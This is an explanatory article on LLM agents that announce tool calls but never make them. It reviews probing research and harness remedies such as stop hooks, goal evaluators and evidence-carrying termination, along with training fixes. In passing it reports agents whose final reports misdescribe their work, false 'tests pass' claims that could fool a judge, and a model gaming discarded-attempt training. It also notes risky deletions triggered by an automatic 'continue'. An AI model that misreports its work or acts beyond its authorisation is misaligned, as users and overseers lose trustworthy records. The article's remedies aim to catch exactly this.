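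Here **h** is the hidden state, **w** is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers leave the model unchanged and adjust only **w** and *b* until the probe's output matches labels they already have, then test the probe on new examples. The weights also define a direction, and moving the hidden state along it raises the probe's estimate.

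A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information that predicts the label, but not that the model uses it. Suppose the labels mark which sums a model gets wrong without a calculator. Long sums are harder, and the hidden state probably reflects a sum's length, so a probe could predict the labels well from length alone. In that case, the probe's accuracy wouldn't show that the model represents its own need for a calculator.

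### Ten attempts without a tool

Earlier studies usually had people or a strong model decide which questions require a tool. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, based that decision on each model's own performance instead. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability.

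Each model answered every question ten times without tools. A question counted as needing a tool for that model unless all ten answers were right. The model then answered again with a calculator or a search tool available, and the researchers recorded whether it called the tool.

Llama-3.1-8B had these results on arithmetic:

| | Called the calculator | Answered directly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
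| Needed the calculator | 419 | 1,204 | 1,623 |
| Didn't need it | 335 | 2,042 | 2,377 |

The model missed 1,204 needed calls and made 335 needless ones across 4,000 problems, a mismatch rate of 38.5%. It called the calculator for 26% of the problems that needed it and 14% of those that didn't, so need made only a small difference to its behaviour.

Qwen3-8B had a similar mismatch rate, 41.7%, but for almost the opposite reason. Of its 1,666 errors, 1,526 were needless calls, and it left out a necessary call on only 3.5% of the problems. Across the four models, the lowest mismatch rate on arithmetic was 26.5% and the highest was 54.0%. On TruthfulQA, the rates were between 30.8% and 41.8%. Because these rates include needless calls, they do not measure how often a model fails to act on a need, or how often it announces a call without making it.

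The ten-attempt rule is also strict. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten attempts, which would put the problem in the "needed" row even though answering directly would still be reasonable. With five attempts instead of ten, the share of arithmetic problems for which Llama-3.1-8B was counted as needing a calculator falls from 40.6% to 33.9%.

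### Between recognition and action

Cheng and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call it. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. On arithmetic, the need probes scored above 0.4 across much of the middle and late layers in most models. On TruthfulQA they did so in far fewer places, perhaps because the wording of a factual question gives little indication of how hard it is. The action probes scored above 0.4 over broad regions of nearly every model on both tasks.

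The researchers then compared the directions of the two kinds of probe using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the two Qwen models, the directions were fairly similar at some intermediate positions on arithmetic. But they were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token of the question, just before the model generates its first output token. The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, with final-layer similarities of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

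To find where the errors arose, Cheng and colleagues treated the need probe's output at this last position as the model's estimate of whether it needed a tool. An error could come from a wrong estimate or from an action that contradicted a correct one. In the two models they traced, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, most errors on both tasks came from actions that contradicted a correct estimate.

Another of their experiments allows a rough check. On questions kept out of the probe's training, they forced the model to call a tool when the need probe predicted a need and blocked the call when it didn't, so any remaining mismatch was a probe error. For Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, mismatches fell from 37.8% to 14.8% of problems. If this was the same probe as in the tracing, wrong estimates can explain at most 14.8 of the original 37.8 percentage points, and at least 61% of the mismatches arose between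 recognition and action.

The table gives the same calculation for each case. The last column, computed from the full datasets, shows what the mismatch rate would have been if the model had never called a tool.

| Model and task | Mismatches, unaided | Following the probe | Minimum share after recognition | Never calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 42% | 9% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30% | 20% | 35% | 26% |
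| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 38% | 15% | 61% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 29% | 16% | 45% | 28% |

The 77% for Qwen3-8B is less impressive than it looks. Taking away its calculator would have removed about two-thirds of its arithmetic mismatches, because most of them were needless calls. The arithmetic result for Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence of a gap. Never calling the tool would have made its mismatches slightly more common, whereas following the probe more than halved them.

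Uncertainty about whether a tool is needed doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because many of the contradictory actions occurred when the probe's estimate was close to 0 or 1.

### Larger models

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, probed the hidden states of six models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, just before the first output token. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probes ranked the task that needed a tool higher 89% to 96% of the time.

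Sun and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their need probe may partly detect surface signs of difficulty. Their tasks make this hard to rule out, since the easy ones include 20 + 20 and the hard ones include multiplying numbers in the billions. Another probe, trained only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, did nearly as well at one setting as the need probe.

Outside researchers can't probe most commercial models because the developers don't release the hidden states. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) instead asked 18 models which tools a task needed, then separately let them attempt it. On 310 tasks that required tools, GPT-5.5 named the right tools but used the wrong set 9% of the time. Qwen3-235B did so 44% of the time in its standard version and 4% in the version that reasons before acting. A set could be wrong because a tool was missing, extra or unsuitable,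 but Li and colleagues identify missing calls as the main fault on these tasks.

Reasoning didn't close the gap between judgment and action when no call was needed. On tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5.5 correctly said that none was needed and then used one anyway in 45% of cases. The gap therefore exists in much larger models than those Cheng and colleagues traced, but it often leads to unnecessary calls.

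### When the judgment is in writing

An announced action becomes part of the text the model continues from, so evidence about written judgments is more relevant than evidence about hidden ones. Cheng and colleagues had each model write "yes" or "no" to whether it needed a tool, then told it to answer the original question. The models contradicted their written answers in 2% to 20% of cases on arithmetic and 0% to 36% on TruthfulQA. The 0% came from Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote "no" every time and never called the tool.

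In most cases, the models' actions matched these written answers more consistently than they matched the probe's estimates. Cheng and colleagues expected this, because an answer in the conversation makes a consistent action more likely. An announcement should have a similar effect, which counts against the gap between knowing that a tool is needed and calling it as an explanation for why models announce actions they don't perform.

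Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found stronger evidence that text steers action. They had gpt-oss-20b, a model trained on the Harmony format, move through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose one of the four possible moves. The commitment point was the point after which this choice no longer changed.

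The median commitment point came about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the model also explicitly stated its chosen move in the reasoning. In nearly all of them, the forced choice had settled before the statement, typically 523 tokens earlier. If announcements in tool loops work the same way, the model already favours the action when it writes "I'll run the tests now." That makes the missing call harder to explain.

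Okcu and colleagues then transplanted reasoning from one decision into another where the model had chosen a different move. The model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they cut the reasoning, and the original move 0.13 to 0.17. Even inserting a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct usually changed the forced choice, and it did so in 62.5% of cases where the model already gave its eventual move a probability of at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of all cases.

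In three examples, the model chose to move into a wall even though it correctly answered a separate question about whether the wall blocked its way. However, the experiment can't show why an agent stops, because the model had to pick a move at every step and couldn't end its turn.

Search agents do not always act on their written judgments. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested seven agents with a search tool that could be made to fail. Where the study recorded their judgments, the agents judged the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them. When the harness made it answer at that point, it was right on 114.

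Many of these judgments were answers to a side question that the agent never saw again, but the open-weight models also made them in their own reasoning. After judging five results in a row useless in that reasoning, they stopped to answer on at most 0.4% of questions, except for Qwen3-32B, which did so on 6%. Showing the smaller models a running count of useless results didn't make them stop. Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception, stopping somewhat more often as the failures accumulated.

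The sentence that Okcu and colleagues inserted named a specific next action, whereas "This result is useless" leaves the next step open. This may be why the inserted sentence had so much more influence. An announcement also names an action, so it should be the stronger kind of guide too. But naming an action doesn't guarantee that the model will act accordingly. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that all six models tested sometimes refused a request in text while making the tool call they were refusing.

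### Two models that described calls and made none

Sun and colleagues report the result closest to a model announcing a call without making it. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B made an average of 3,708 calls across 2,250 tasks. When the prompt asked it to reason first about whether it needed a tool, it made 2. Llama-3.3-70B went from 4,377 calls to none. Accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2% for the 8B model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the 70B model. Sun and colleagues report that the models narrated an intention to call tools but never produced a valid call.

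Some of these responses may well announce calls that the models never made. But the results count "valid" calls, not announcements, so the models may instead have written malformed calls or put calls where the parser didn't look. The 70B model also made no calls when the prompt said that tool use was mandatory. Tool calling seems to have broken down completely under one kind of prompt, whereas the agents in the vendors' guides usually make their calls and only occasionally stop.

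Sun and colleagues point out that their probes still detected the need for a tool in both Llama models, but those probes read the hidden state before the model had written anything. The probes therefore can't show whether that information remained, or still had any influence, once the model had described the call it was going to make.

### From single questions to tool loops

Cheng and colleagues measured a gap between the hidden state and the first output token. An agent that writes "I'll run the tests now" has already expressed the need for a tool in its output. If it then fails to make the call, a gap that explains the failure would have to occur later, between the announcement and the token that follows it.

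Arithmetic and agent tasks also differ in what happens when the model doesn't call the tool. A model that works out 34 × 75 without a calculator has still attempted the task, and it may be right. An agent can't run a test suite without a tool, so if it announces a test run and then ends its turn, the work is left undone. On arithmetic, some of the gap between knowing that a tool is needed and calling it may just come from models guessing the answer.

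Near-orthogonal probes don't prove that need and action have separate mechanisms. Llama-3.1-8B called the calculator only somewhat more often when it needed one, so probes trained on need and on calls were bound to learn different things. Their low similarity partly reflects this mismatch between need and calls. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so unrelated directions would also produce a value near zero.

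Noise in the probes could lower the similarity further. Researchers could check this by training two need probes on separate halves of the data. If those two were also nearly at right angles, the comparison between the need and action probes would mean little.

Cheng and colleagues found causal evidence for the action direction by pushing the hidden state along it. Both models then made every calculator call they had previously left out. On TruthfulQA, the same intervention produced 98% of Llama-3.1-8B's missing calls and 66% of Qwen3-8B's. Cheng and colleagues didn't test the need direction this way because, they argue, no output faithfully reveals what a model internally recognises, so the evidence about need is only correlational.

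### The missing experiment

A direct test would read and alter the model's hidden state just after an announcement. Researchers could adapt a method from *ETA* (Mitra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to make agents faster by cutting off reasoning once the model had settled on a tool call. While Qwen3-32B was reasoning, the software made a temporary copy of its state, ended the reasoning in the copy, and read the probability that the next token would open a tool call.

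Over 7,133 readings, this probability distinguished turns that ended in a call from those that didn't with a ranking accuracy of 86%. The model's confidence in which tool it would call distinguished them with an accuracy of only 64%. A model that is about to call nothing can still strongly favour one tool if made to call something. An announcement that names a tool may therefore be poor evidence that a call is coming.

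When a model announces an action but doesn't perform it, researchers would instead read the hidden state after the last word of the announcement. They could build pairs of histories that both end in "I'll run the tests now," where the tests have already passed since the last edit in one history but haven't run in the other. If both histories had the same length and announcement, a need probe couldn't succeed just by detecting how difficult the task looks. The researchers would then compare the probe's estimate with the probability of a call and push the hidden state in each direction.

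| Finding after the announcement | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The probe detects need, a call is unlikely, and only pushing along the action direction restores it | A gap between need and action |
| Pushing along the need direction also restores the call | Need does affect calling, but too weakly |
| The probe no longer detects need | The information was lost before the choice |
| Wording or message labels change the chance of a call while detected need stays the same | The format affects the step from need to call |

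If pushing the model's hidden state failed to change its behavior, the result would be hard to interpret. Okcu and colleagues could read from the hidden state how settled the model's choice was, but pushing along a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. The information may still have affected the choice in a way that their edits didn't change. In a format like Harmony, the model may also make the decisive choice before the announcement, so researchers would need to read the hidden state at that earlier point too.

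A simpler version needs no access to hidden states. Sun and colleagues began each response with either "I need to use a tool for this question" or "I can solve this directly without using a tool" and let the model continue. As they gave more responses the second opening, Qwen3-1.7B's calls fell from 2,512 to 293, but Llama-3.3-70B's fell only from 2,976 to 2,804. The larger model evidently often called a tool even after the second opening. These totals combine both openings, so separate counts would be needed to show how often a model makes no call after the first.

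In either version, the histories being compared would have to match in every respect except the one being tested, because an irrelevant exchange can change whether a model makes a call. Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, gave a DeepSeek model a simulated door to open and the option of first checking a key whose status it already had. The model checked the key in 14 of 48 sessions. It never did so when the conversation began with the user saying "Penguins are birds" and the assistant replying "Understood."

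The harness must also leave the tools available. In four of Yin's earlier sessions, the agent checked an inbox and said it would request a missing item, but the harness had removed its tools after the first call. In a transcript without the tool list, each of these would look as if the agent could have made the request but only announced it.

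## Instructions and checks that keep a turn open

Developers who use someone else's model can't retrain it, but they control the prompt and usually the harness. Most of the remedies below apply when the turn would otherwise end, so developers can use them without knowing why the model stops.

This section uses one example throughout. A user asks an agent to fix a login bug and make sure the tests pass. The agent edits `auth.ts`, writes "The session token now refreshes correctly. I'll now run the tests," and stops. The response contains no tool call, and its stop reason is `end_turn`.

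### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to add a paragraph to the system prompt. For Fable 5, Anthropic recommends reminding the model to check its last paragraph before ending the turn. If that paragraph is only a promise, a plan, an analysis or a question to the user, the model should do the work at once with tool calls. The Anthropic guide to Fable 5.1 adds that this includes retrying after errors and looking up missing information. The check is in the same block of text as the sentence about the user not watching.

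A second block for Fable 5.1 mainly covers the scope of the work. It includes the rule that a step the model has decided on is "something to run, not to announce." Anthropic recommends using both blocks but reports that the first alone keeps most of the effect.

For GPT-6.2, OpenAI suggests a similar check on the final response. If the response is a plan, a suggested next step or a request for a routine decision, the model should continue on its own if it has authorization. OpenAI's persistence reminder for GPT-4.1 more bluntly tells the model to keep going until it is sure that it has solved the problem.

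In the example, a model that followed these instructions would write "I'll now run the tests" and then make the call, making the sentence an ordinary preamble. But the model has to apply the rule before it generates the token that ends its turn. A model with hidden reasoning can check a message before writing it, but GPT-4.1 has no such stage. The instruction also works only if the same model that left out the call follows it. Anthropic describes written instructions as "advisory" in its advice on its coding agent, Claude Code, in contrast to checks that the harness runs every time.

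Anthropic gives no figures for its reminders. OpenAI's gain of nearly 20% for GPT-4.1 came from combining the persistence reminder with reminders to plan and to use tools instead of guessing. OpenAI separately reports that prompting for explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4%, so the planning reminder probably explains only a small part of the gain. It's unclear how much of the rest came from each of the other two.

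### An explicit way to finish

A harness can also stop treating plain text as the end of a turn. In this version of the loop, only two tools can end it:

```
repeat:
    response = model(conversation)
    add response to conversation
    if response calls finish or ask_user:
        return its message to the user
    if response contains other tool calls:
        run them and add the results
    else:
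        add "No tool call found. Continue, or call finish or ask_user."
        after three of these in a row, return control to the user
```

*Agents yield plans instead of answers*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, discusses agents that wrote "I will now…" instead of acting. A developer there suggested having the agent end its turn by calling a tool for finishing the task or responding to the user, with limits on loops, tokens and repeated calls to a failing tool as a backup.

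Langroid lets developers choose what happens after a message with no tool call. The harness can pass the message to the user, end the task or run the developer's own function. It can also send the model a reminder, as GitHub Copilot's autonomous mode does. Langroid's sample reminder is an instruction to try again if the model left out a tool call, or to call `done_tool` if the message was intended as its final answer.

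With this rule, the agent in the example gets another step and will probably use it to run the tests. According to Anthropic, a plain "continue" is enough to restart Fable 5. The rule doesn't depend on wording, so it also catches an agent that stops early without announcing anything, but it misses one that calls `finish` with "I'll now run the tests" as its closing message.

A reminder also can't supply a missing tool. The developer who started the forum thread usually saw the problem when the agent expected a tool that didn't exist or when a tool had failed, though it sometimes happened without either. An agent without a working tool may repeat its plan after every reminder, so the loop needs a limit.

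The main drawback is an extra model call whenever the agent gives a proper answer without calling `finish`. The reminders also accumulate in the history. If a harness deletes them or otherwise edits earlier messages, Anthropic's interface may reject the request or discard the reasoning that followed the edit. OpenAI's Responses interface also drops reasoning after such edits, starting with GPT-6.2. It's safer to leave the reminders in place, or to use Anthropic's temporary system messages, which the interface hides from the model once a newer user message arrives.

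### Talking to the user without stopping

An agent may end its turn because it has no other way to send the user a message. For long, unattended work, Anthropic recommends a tool named `send_to_user`. The application displays the message and returns an acknowledgement to the model, and the loop continues as after any other tool call.

If the agent in the example had sent its announcement through this tool, it would have had another step in which to run the tests. However, the tool is for content the user must read word for word, such as a draft or the answer to a question, and Anthropic advises against using it for narration. Fable 5 also rarely calls the tool unless the system prompt specifies when to use it. The announcement would therefore probably arrive as plain text, and the turn would end as before.

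OpenAI recommends a comparable tool for questions, `request_user_input_async`, which lets GPT-6.2 ask for clarification and continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

### A second model reads the last message

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has a "next speaker check" that decides whether the model should continue or the user should reply. Weaxs (2025) explains in *GEMINI-CLI Settings Parameter Details* that the software lets the model continue after a tool result or an empty message. In other cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the exchange and decides. It should let the agent continue after "I'll now run the tests" and have it wait for the user after a real question.

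In January 2026, Google's *Gemini CLI Configuration* listed the check as on by default. By July, Google's *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)* listed it as skipped by default. The settings page doesn't explain the change. Perhaps newer models needed the check less, or perhaps it wasn't worth an extra model call at the end of each turn.

The value of a judge also depends on how common the failure is. As an invented example, suppose a judge catches 95% of unperformed announcements but wrongly continues 2% of turns that ended properly. If 1% of 10,000 turns end on an unperformed announcement, the judge correctly continues 95 turns and wrongly continues 198. If 18% do, as in the earlier calculation for 200-step tasks, it correctly continues 1,710 and wrongly continues 164. The same check could therefore be well worth having for long jobs even if it is a nuisance in short chats.

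The judge has to look for steps due in the current turn. The checker in *Empty Commitments* ignores these, so it would miss the example. With OpenAI's models, a harness may not need a judge if the last message has the `phase` label `commentary`, which marks it as an intermediate note.

### Stop hooks

Claude Code lets developers attach their own checks, called hooks, to fixed points in a session. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a Stop hook runs when the main agent finishes responding, unless the user interrupted it or an API error ended the turn. The hook receives the agent's last message and can either allow the stop or block it and send Claude a reason to continue.

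A simple hook could search the message for "I'll now." It would catch "I'll now run the tests" but miss "Next step: running the tests." A hook that runs the test suite itself doesn't depend on the wording. If the tests fail, it blocks the stop and sends Claude the output; otherwise, it lets the turn end. In that case the hook has checked the code, but the user still reads "I'll now run the tests" and doesn't learn that they have already passed.

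A hook that looks for promises must also allow for background work. Claude may start a long build, write "I'll report back when it finishes," and rightly end its turn, because Claude Code starts a new turn when the result arrives. The hook therefore receives lists of running tasks and scheduled wake-ups.

Claude Code overrides a Stop hook after eight continuations in a row. Each tool call resets the count, so the limit stops an agent that keeps replying with text but not one that rereads a file between attempts. Developers can raise the limit, or write a hook that lets the turn end sooner by checking `stop_hook_active`, an input field that shows whether a hook has already kept the turn open.

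OpenAI's Codex used to let a Stop hook block only once in a row. *[hooks] stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics (#14532)*, a change to its source code, removed that limit, so a hook could keep Codex running forever. A single block might be enough for a forgotten call, but a hook that waits for tests to pass may need many.

Hooks can use a model where a script isn't enough. In its guide to hooks, Anthropic describes a prompt-based hook, which makes one model call to judge the hook's input, and an experimental agent-based hook, which can read files and run commands for up to 50 steps. The agent-based hook could check whether the tests pass, but it takes longer and has a default limit of 60 seconds.

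### Goal conditions

The `/goal` command in Claude Code sets up a prompt-based Stop hook without any configuration. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* gives an example goal that all tests in `test/auth` pass and the lint step, an automatic check of the code, is clean. After each turn, a small model, Claude Haiku by default, reads the goal and the conversation and returns "met," "impossible" or "not yet met." Either of the first two clears the goal. After "not yet met," Claude starts another turn with the small model's reason as guidance.

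In the example, the conversation contains no test results, so the evaluator should return "not yet met." However, the evaluator can't call tools and judges only what is in the conversation, so a false "All tests pass" might mislead it. The same claim wouldn't affect a script that runs the tests. Anthropic therefore advises users to name a check in the condition, such as "`npm test` exits 0," so that Claude has to produce the evidence.

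Anthropic says the evaluator's token cost is typically negligible compared with the main model's. The extra turns can cost much more, so a user may want to add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns." If Claude replies several times in a row without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop and returns control with the goal still set.

### Requiring evidence

A model that judges completion can accept an answer because it sounds plausible. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a stricter rule called evidence-carrying termination, under which an agent can declare a task complete only if a program can trace every part of its answer to a tool result. It works as follows:

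1. A contract, which the agent can't write or change during the run, lists the values the answer must contain, what each must cover and which calculations are allowed.
2. As the agent works, software stores a receipt for each tool call, recording whether it succeeded, what it returned and which entity and dates it covers.
3. To finish, the agent submits a certificate that gives each required value, the receipts behind it and the calculation that produced it.
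4. A program checks that the certificate belongs to this task and this set of receipts, that no value is missing, and that every receipt is valid and covers the right thing. It then repeats each calculation.
5. If every check passes, the program returns `COMPLETE`. Otherwise it returns `CONTINUE` with codes for what went wrong.

Suppose the task is to find how much a shop's sales rose from March to April. The agent answers 1,200 and cites receipts for 8,000 and 9,200. The program confirms that the receipts cover that shop and those months, subtracts 8,000 from 9,200 and accepts the answer. If the second receipt were for May, the program would reject the certificate even if 1,200 happened to be right.

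Liu first tested the rule on fixed snapshots of 36 data tasks, each in a clean version and in eight versions with different kinds of fault. The program accepted all 36 clean snapshots and none of the 288 faulty ones. An existing critic with permissive shortcuts accepted 252 faulty snapshots. A language model that read the full record accepted 56 faulty snapshots and rejected 18 clean ones. Liu acknowledges that the test favours the rule because the faults match the rule's own checks.

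In the second experiment, agents could continue after a rejection. Liu ran 24 new tasks from two starting points, one with all the evidence in place and one with something missing that the agent could still fix. Running each version three times under each of four policies produced 576 trajectories. The main analysis leaves out two tasks that tested conflicting evidence, so it covers 66 runs per policy from each starting point.

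| Policy | Premature stops, of 66 incomplete | Recoveries, of 66 incomplete | False continuations, of 66 clean | Supported completions, of 132 | Decisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic | 47 | 3 | 0 | 84 | 1.02 |
| Critic with its controller | 40 | 12 | 0 | 92 | 1.09 |
| Model reading the full record | 18 | 19 | 21 | 64 | 2.34 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 18 | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

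The controller, the software around the critic, makes one attempt to recover when the agent is stuck. With evidence-carrying termination, 17 of the 18 agents that recovered went on to complete the task with support.

The absence of premature stops is unsurprising. A premature stop means completing without support, which the program is designed to refuse. The more informative finding is that this strictness didn't reduce supported completions, which were 3.8 percentage points more frequent with evidence-carrying termination than with the controller (95% interval 0.0 to 9.1).

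But preventing a false finish often didn't lead to a supported answer. The 97 supported completions presumably include all 66 clean runs, since none of those falsely continued. That leaves 31 completions among the 66 incomplete runs, compared with 26 for the controller by the same calculation. The other 35 runs didn't reach a supported answer within the budget of four decisions and three extra tool calls, but they also didn't present an unsupported answer as finished.

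Compared with the controller, the rule used an average of 0.90 more decisions, 4,653 more tokens and 2.34 more seconds per run, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. These figures exclude the work of writing the contracts. The rule can't detect a requirement missing from the contract or a false receipt from the recording software. Liu tested one set-up on synthetic data tasks, so the rates may not apply to coding agents.

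The experiment measured unsupported claims of completion, not unperformed announcements, but the program would return `CONTINUE` for "I'll now run the tests" because that message contains no certificate. A contract for coding would need to require a test result from after the last edit. Otherwise, an agent could cite a passing run from before it changed the code.

### When the agent should wait

Now suppose a user asks an agent to delete the test accounts from a customer database. The agent deletes 300 accounts that are plainly tests and finds 40 more with test-like names and paid invoices. It stops with the question "Should I delete these too?" It has done everything that doesn't depend on the answer, and a wrong guess could destroy customer records, so it should wait. The remedies treat this message differently:

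| Remedy | What happens after the question |
|---|---|
| Last-paragraph check | The model should stop, because Anthropic makes an exception for destructive actions, but it may treat the question as unfinished work |
| Exit only through `finish` | The harness rejects the question unless it also offers a tool such as `ask_user` |
| Automatic "continue" | The model may take the message as a yes |
| Next-speaker check | The harness waits, if the judge recognises a real question |
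| Stop hook that counts test accounts | The hook blocks the stop because 40 accounts remain |
| Goal of "no test accounts remain" | The evaluator returns "not yet met," and Claude starts another turn |
| Evidence-carrying termination | The program returns `CONTINUE`, so the harness needs a separate exit for questions |

The automatic "continue" is the most dangerous, because after a yes-or-no question it reads as permission. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, similar pressure, in the form of repeated messages not to leave a task unfinished, doubled the share of runs with a violation. A safer message would tell the model to carry out any announced step that the user has already authorized, and to call `ask_user` if it needs a decision. It should also state that it comes from the harness and doesn't answer any question.

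Langroid's sample reminder has a related gap because it covers a forgotten tool call and a final answer but not a question to the user. If the agent talks to people, the developer can use Langroid's option to pass plain text to the user, but that would also let through announcements of actions the model hasn't performed.

Goals have no verdict for "waiting for the user," and "impossible" doesn't fit because the user could still say yes. If Claude keeps repeating its question without using a tool, Claude Code eventually returns control, but each extra turn gives Claude another chance to delete the accounts. A user could prevent this by adding "or Claude needs a decision from me" to the condition.

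Anthropic says that a goal doesn't change Claude Code's permission mode, so in manual mode Claude still asks before any tool call that the user's settings don't already allow. A developer can let a hook or goal keep the agent working and still require a person's approval for every deletion.

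## Training stated intentions to predict actions

A hook or a goal can keep a turn open, but it doesn't make the model any less likely to write "I'll now run the tests" and stop. Tang and colleagues found a similar limit with promises to do something later. They conclude that getting the model to reliably call the scheduler available to it would require changing the model itself, not only its reply.

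Researchers have tried most of the relevant training methods on related problems, such as getting a driving model to steer the way its reasoning describes. None of the experiments below trained an agent to perform the actions it announces in a tool loop, so they suggest which methods are promising and how those methods might fail, but not how large the gain would be.

### Follow-through and coverage

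A developer who wants announcements to predict actions needs two measures:

- follow-through rate = P(matching call | announcement)
- coverage = P(announced beforehand | call)

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 tool calls and 1,000 announcements, and performs 950 of the announced actions with one call each. After training, it still makes 2,000 calls but announces only 100 of them.

| | Announcements | Performed | Follow-through | Coverage |
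|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 47.5% |
| After training | 100 | 100 | 100% | 5% |

Follow-through is now perfect, but the user gets advance notice of one call in 20 instead of almost one in two. Coverage would be no better as the only measure, because an agent could reach 100% by announcing everything it might do. Few users want notice of every file an agent reads, so a developer might measure coverage only on calls that change something, such as edits, deletions and outgoing messages.

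The closest figures from real work are in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which analysed 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents. In the 2,646 sessions with both a stated plan and a log of actions, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, and 87% of their actions were not in any plan.

These figures aren't rates of unperformed announcements or missing coverage. The comparison used six broad types of action, so a planned test run could count as performed if the agent ran another command. The abandoned steps also include plans that the agent openly changed. The median session had six planned steps and 59 actions, so most actions would have been missing from the plan even if the agent followed it faithfully.

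Whether the agent departed from its plan didn't predict whether the developer later had to modify its code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). Training that treated every departure as a fault would therefore penalize a lot of harmless behaviour.

### A standard that allows a change of plan

Two rules in OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex together make a reasonable standard. Under "promise discipline," the model should avoid committing to tests or broad restructuring of the code "unless you will do them now," and should label anything else as an optional next step. Under "plan closure," the model marks every intention it has stated as done, blocked or cancelled before it finishes. Blocked and cancelled items both need a reason, and blocked items also need a question for the user.

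Without the option to cancel, an agent that had announced a library upgrade would have to install it even after learning that the upgrade breaks the application. The stated reason lets the user object.

A model can easily cancel an action it has announced, however, so developers should count cancelled actions separately from performed ones. When a model reports that an action is done, they should also check the log. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the further an agent's actions departed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan.

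The prompt also instructs the model to record plans in a planning tool and not to message the user about them mid-turn. This could improve follow-through, but it could also reduce coverage unless the application displays the recorded plan.

A written record may help a model keep track of which promises it still has to keep. Wei and colleagues had agents in a team chat keep a ledger of their promises. In four of five models, this stopped the agents from carrying out promises that had been cancelled. With a short policy on who may cancel a promise, gpt-6-luna handled 49% of cases correctly, and adding the ledger raised this to 83%. The agents use the ledger at run time, but a developer could also train a model on trajectories that include one.

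### Changing the examples

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example trajectories token by token, including any turns that announce an action and end without performing it. The simplest remedy is to remove examples that contain such turns.

Deleting whole trajectories would leave the model with less practice at long tasks. If the fault occurs in 0.1% of steps, this filter discards about 1% of ten-step examples but 18% of 200-step examples. It would be better to keep the trajectory and exclude only the faulty ending from training. Even then, the filter adds no good examples, and the model may have learned to stop after "One moment please!" from ordinary conversations elsewhere in its data.

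Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, tested a related filter in reinforcement learning, using models that solved mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. They left a whole attempt out of the training update if it contained a "void turn," a response with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Void turns would include "I'll compute this now" with no code, half-finished code, or repetitive text.

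The filter stabilised training, which otherwise tended to collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 50.5% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, compared with 22.1% for a baseline trained without tools. These results don't measure whether the model carried out the actions it announced.

Leaving an attempt out of training also means that it isn't penalized. As training makes the penalized failures less likely, the ignored ones can become more likely. Something similar happened at Cursor, whose model learned to make invalid tool calls on hard tasks because Cursor was discarding those attempts. If attempts that end with an announcement are discarded, an agent might likewise learn to end hopeless tasks by announcing an action it doesn't perform.

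**Examples that continue into the call.** A developer can instead repair examples in which the agent announces an action and then stops. The developer can resume the agent after the announcement, record the call it makes, and join the two as if the agent had never stopped, or have another model write a short announcement to fit a call already in the data.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) indirectly supports writing the text to fit the action. A teacher model wrote explanations for the training examples to fit the known correct decisions. After training on these examples, the model gave explanations that matched its own decisions about 9 percentage points more often than before training, and 7 points more often than a model rewarded only for correct answers. The task was a single judgment about images, with no tools and no option to stop.

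If every announcement in the repaired examples leads to a call, the model is never trained on cases where a plan is dropped for a good reason. The data should therefore include examples in which an agent finds a problem, cancels the announced action and explains why.

### Rewarding outcomes alone

Reinforcement learning on task outcomes doesn't require a list of announcements, because an attempt scores badly if the model skips a necessary action, such as running the tests. But as the incentive argument showed, this leaves rare failures and unnecessary announcements largely uncorrected.

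There is some evidence that training stated intentions to predict actions helps a model act on what it knows. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on their own reasoning in tic-tac-toe and in bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts. The training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. These games require a move every turn, so they don't test the gap that Cheng and colleagues found between needing a tool and calling it.

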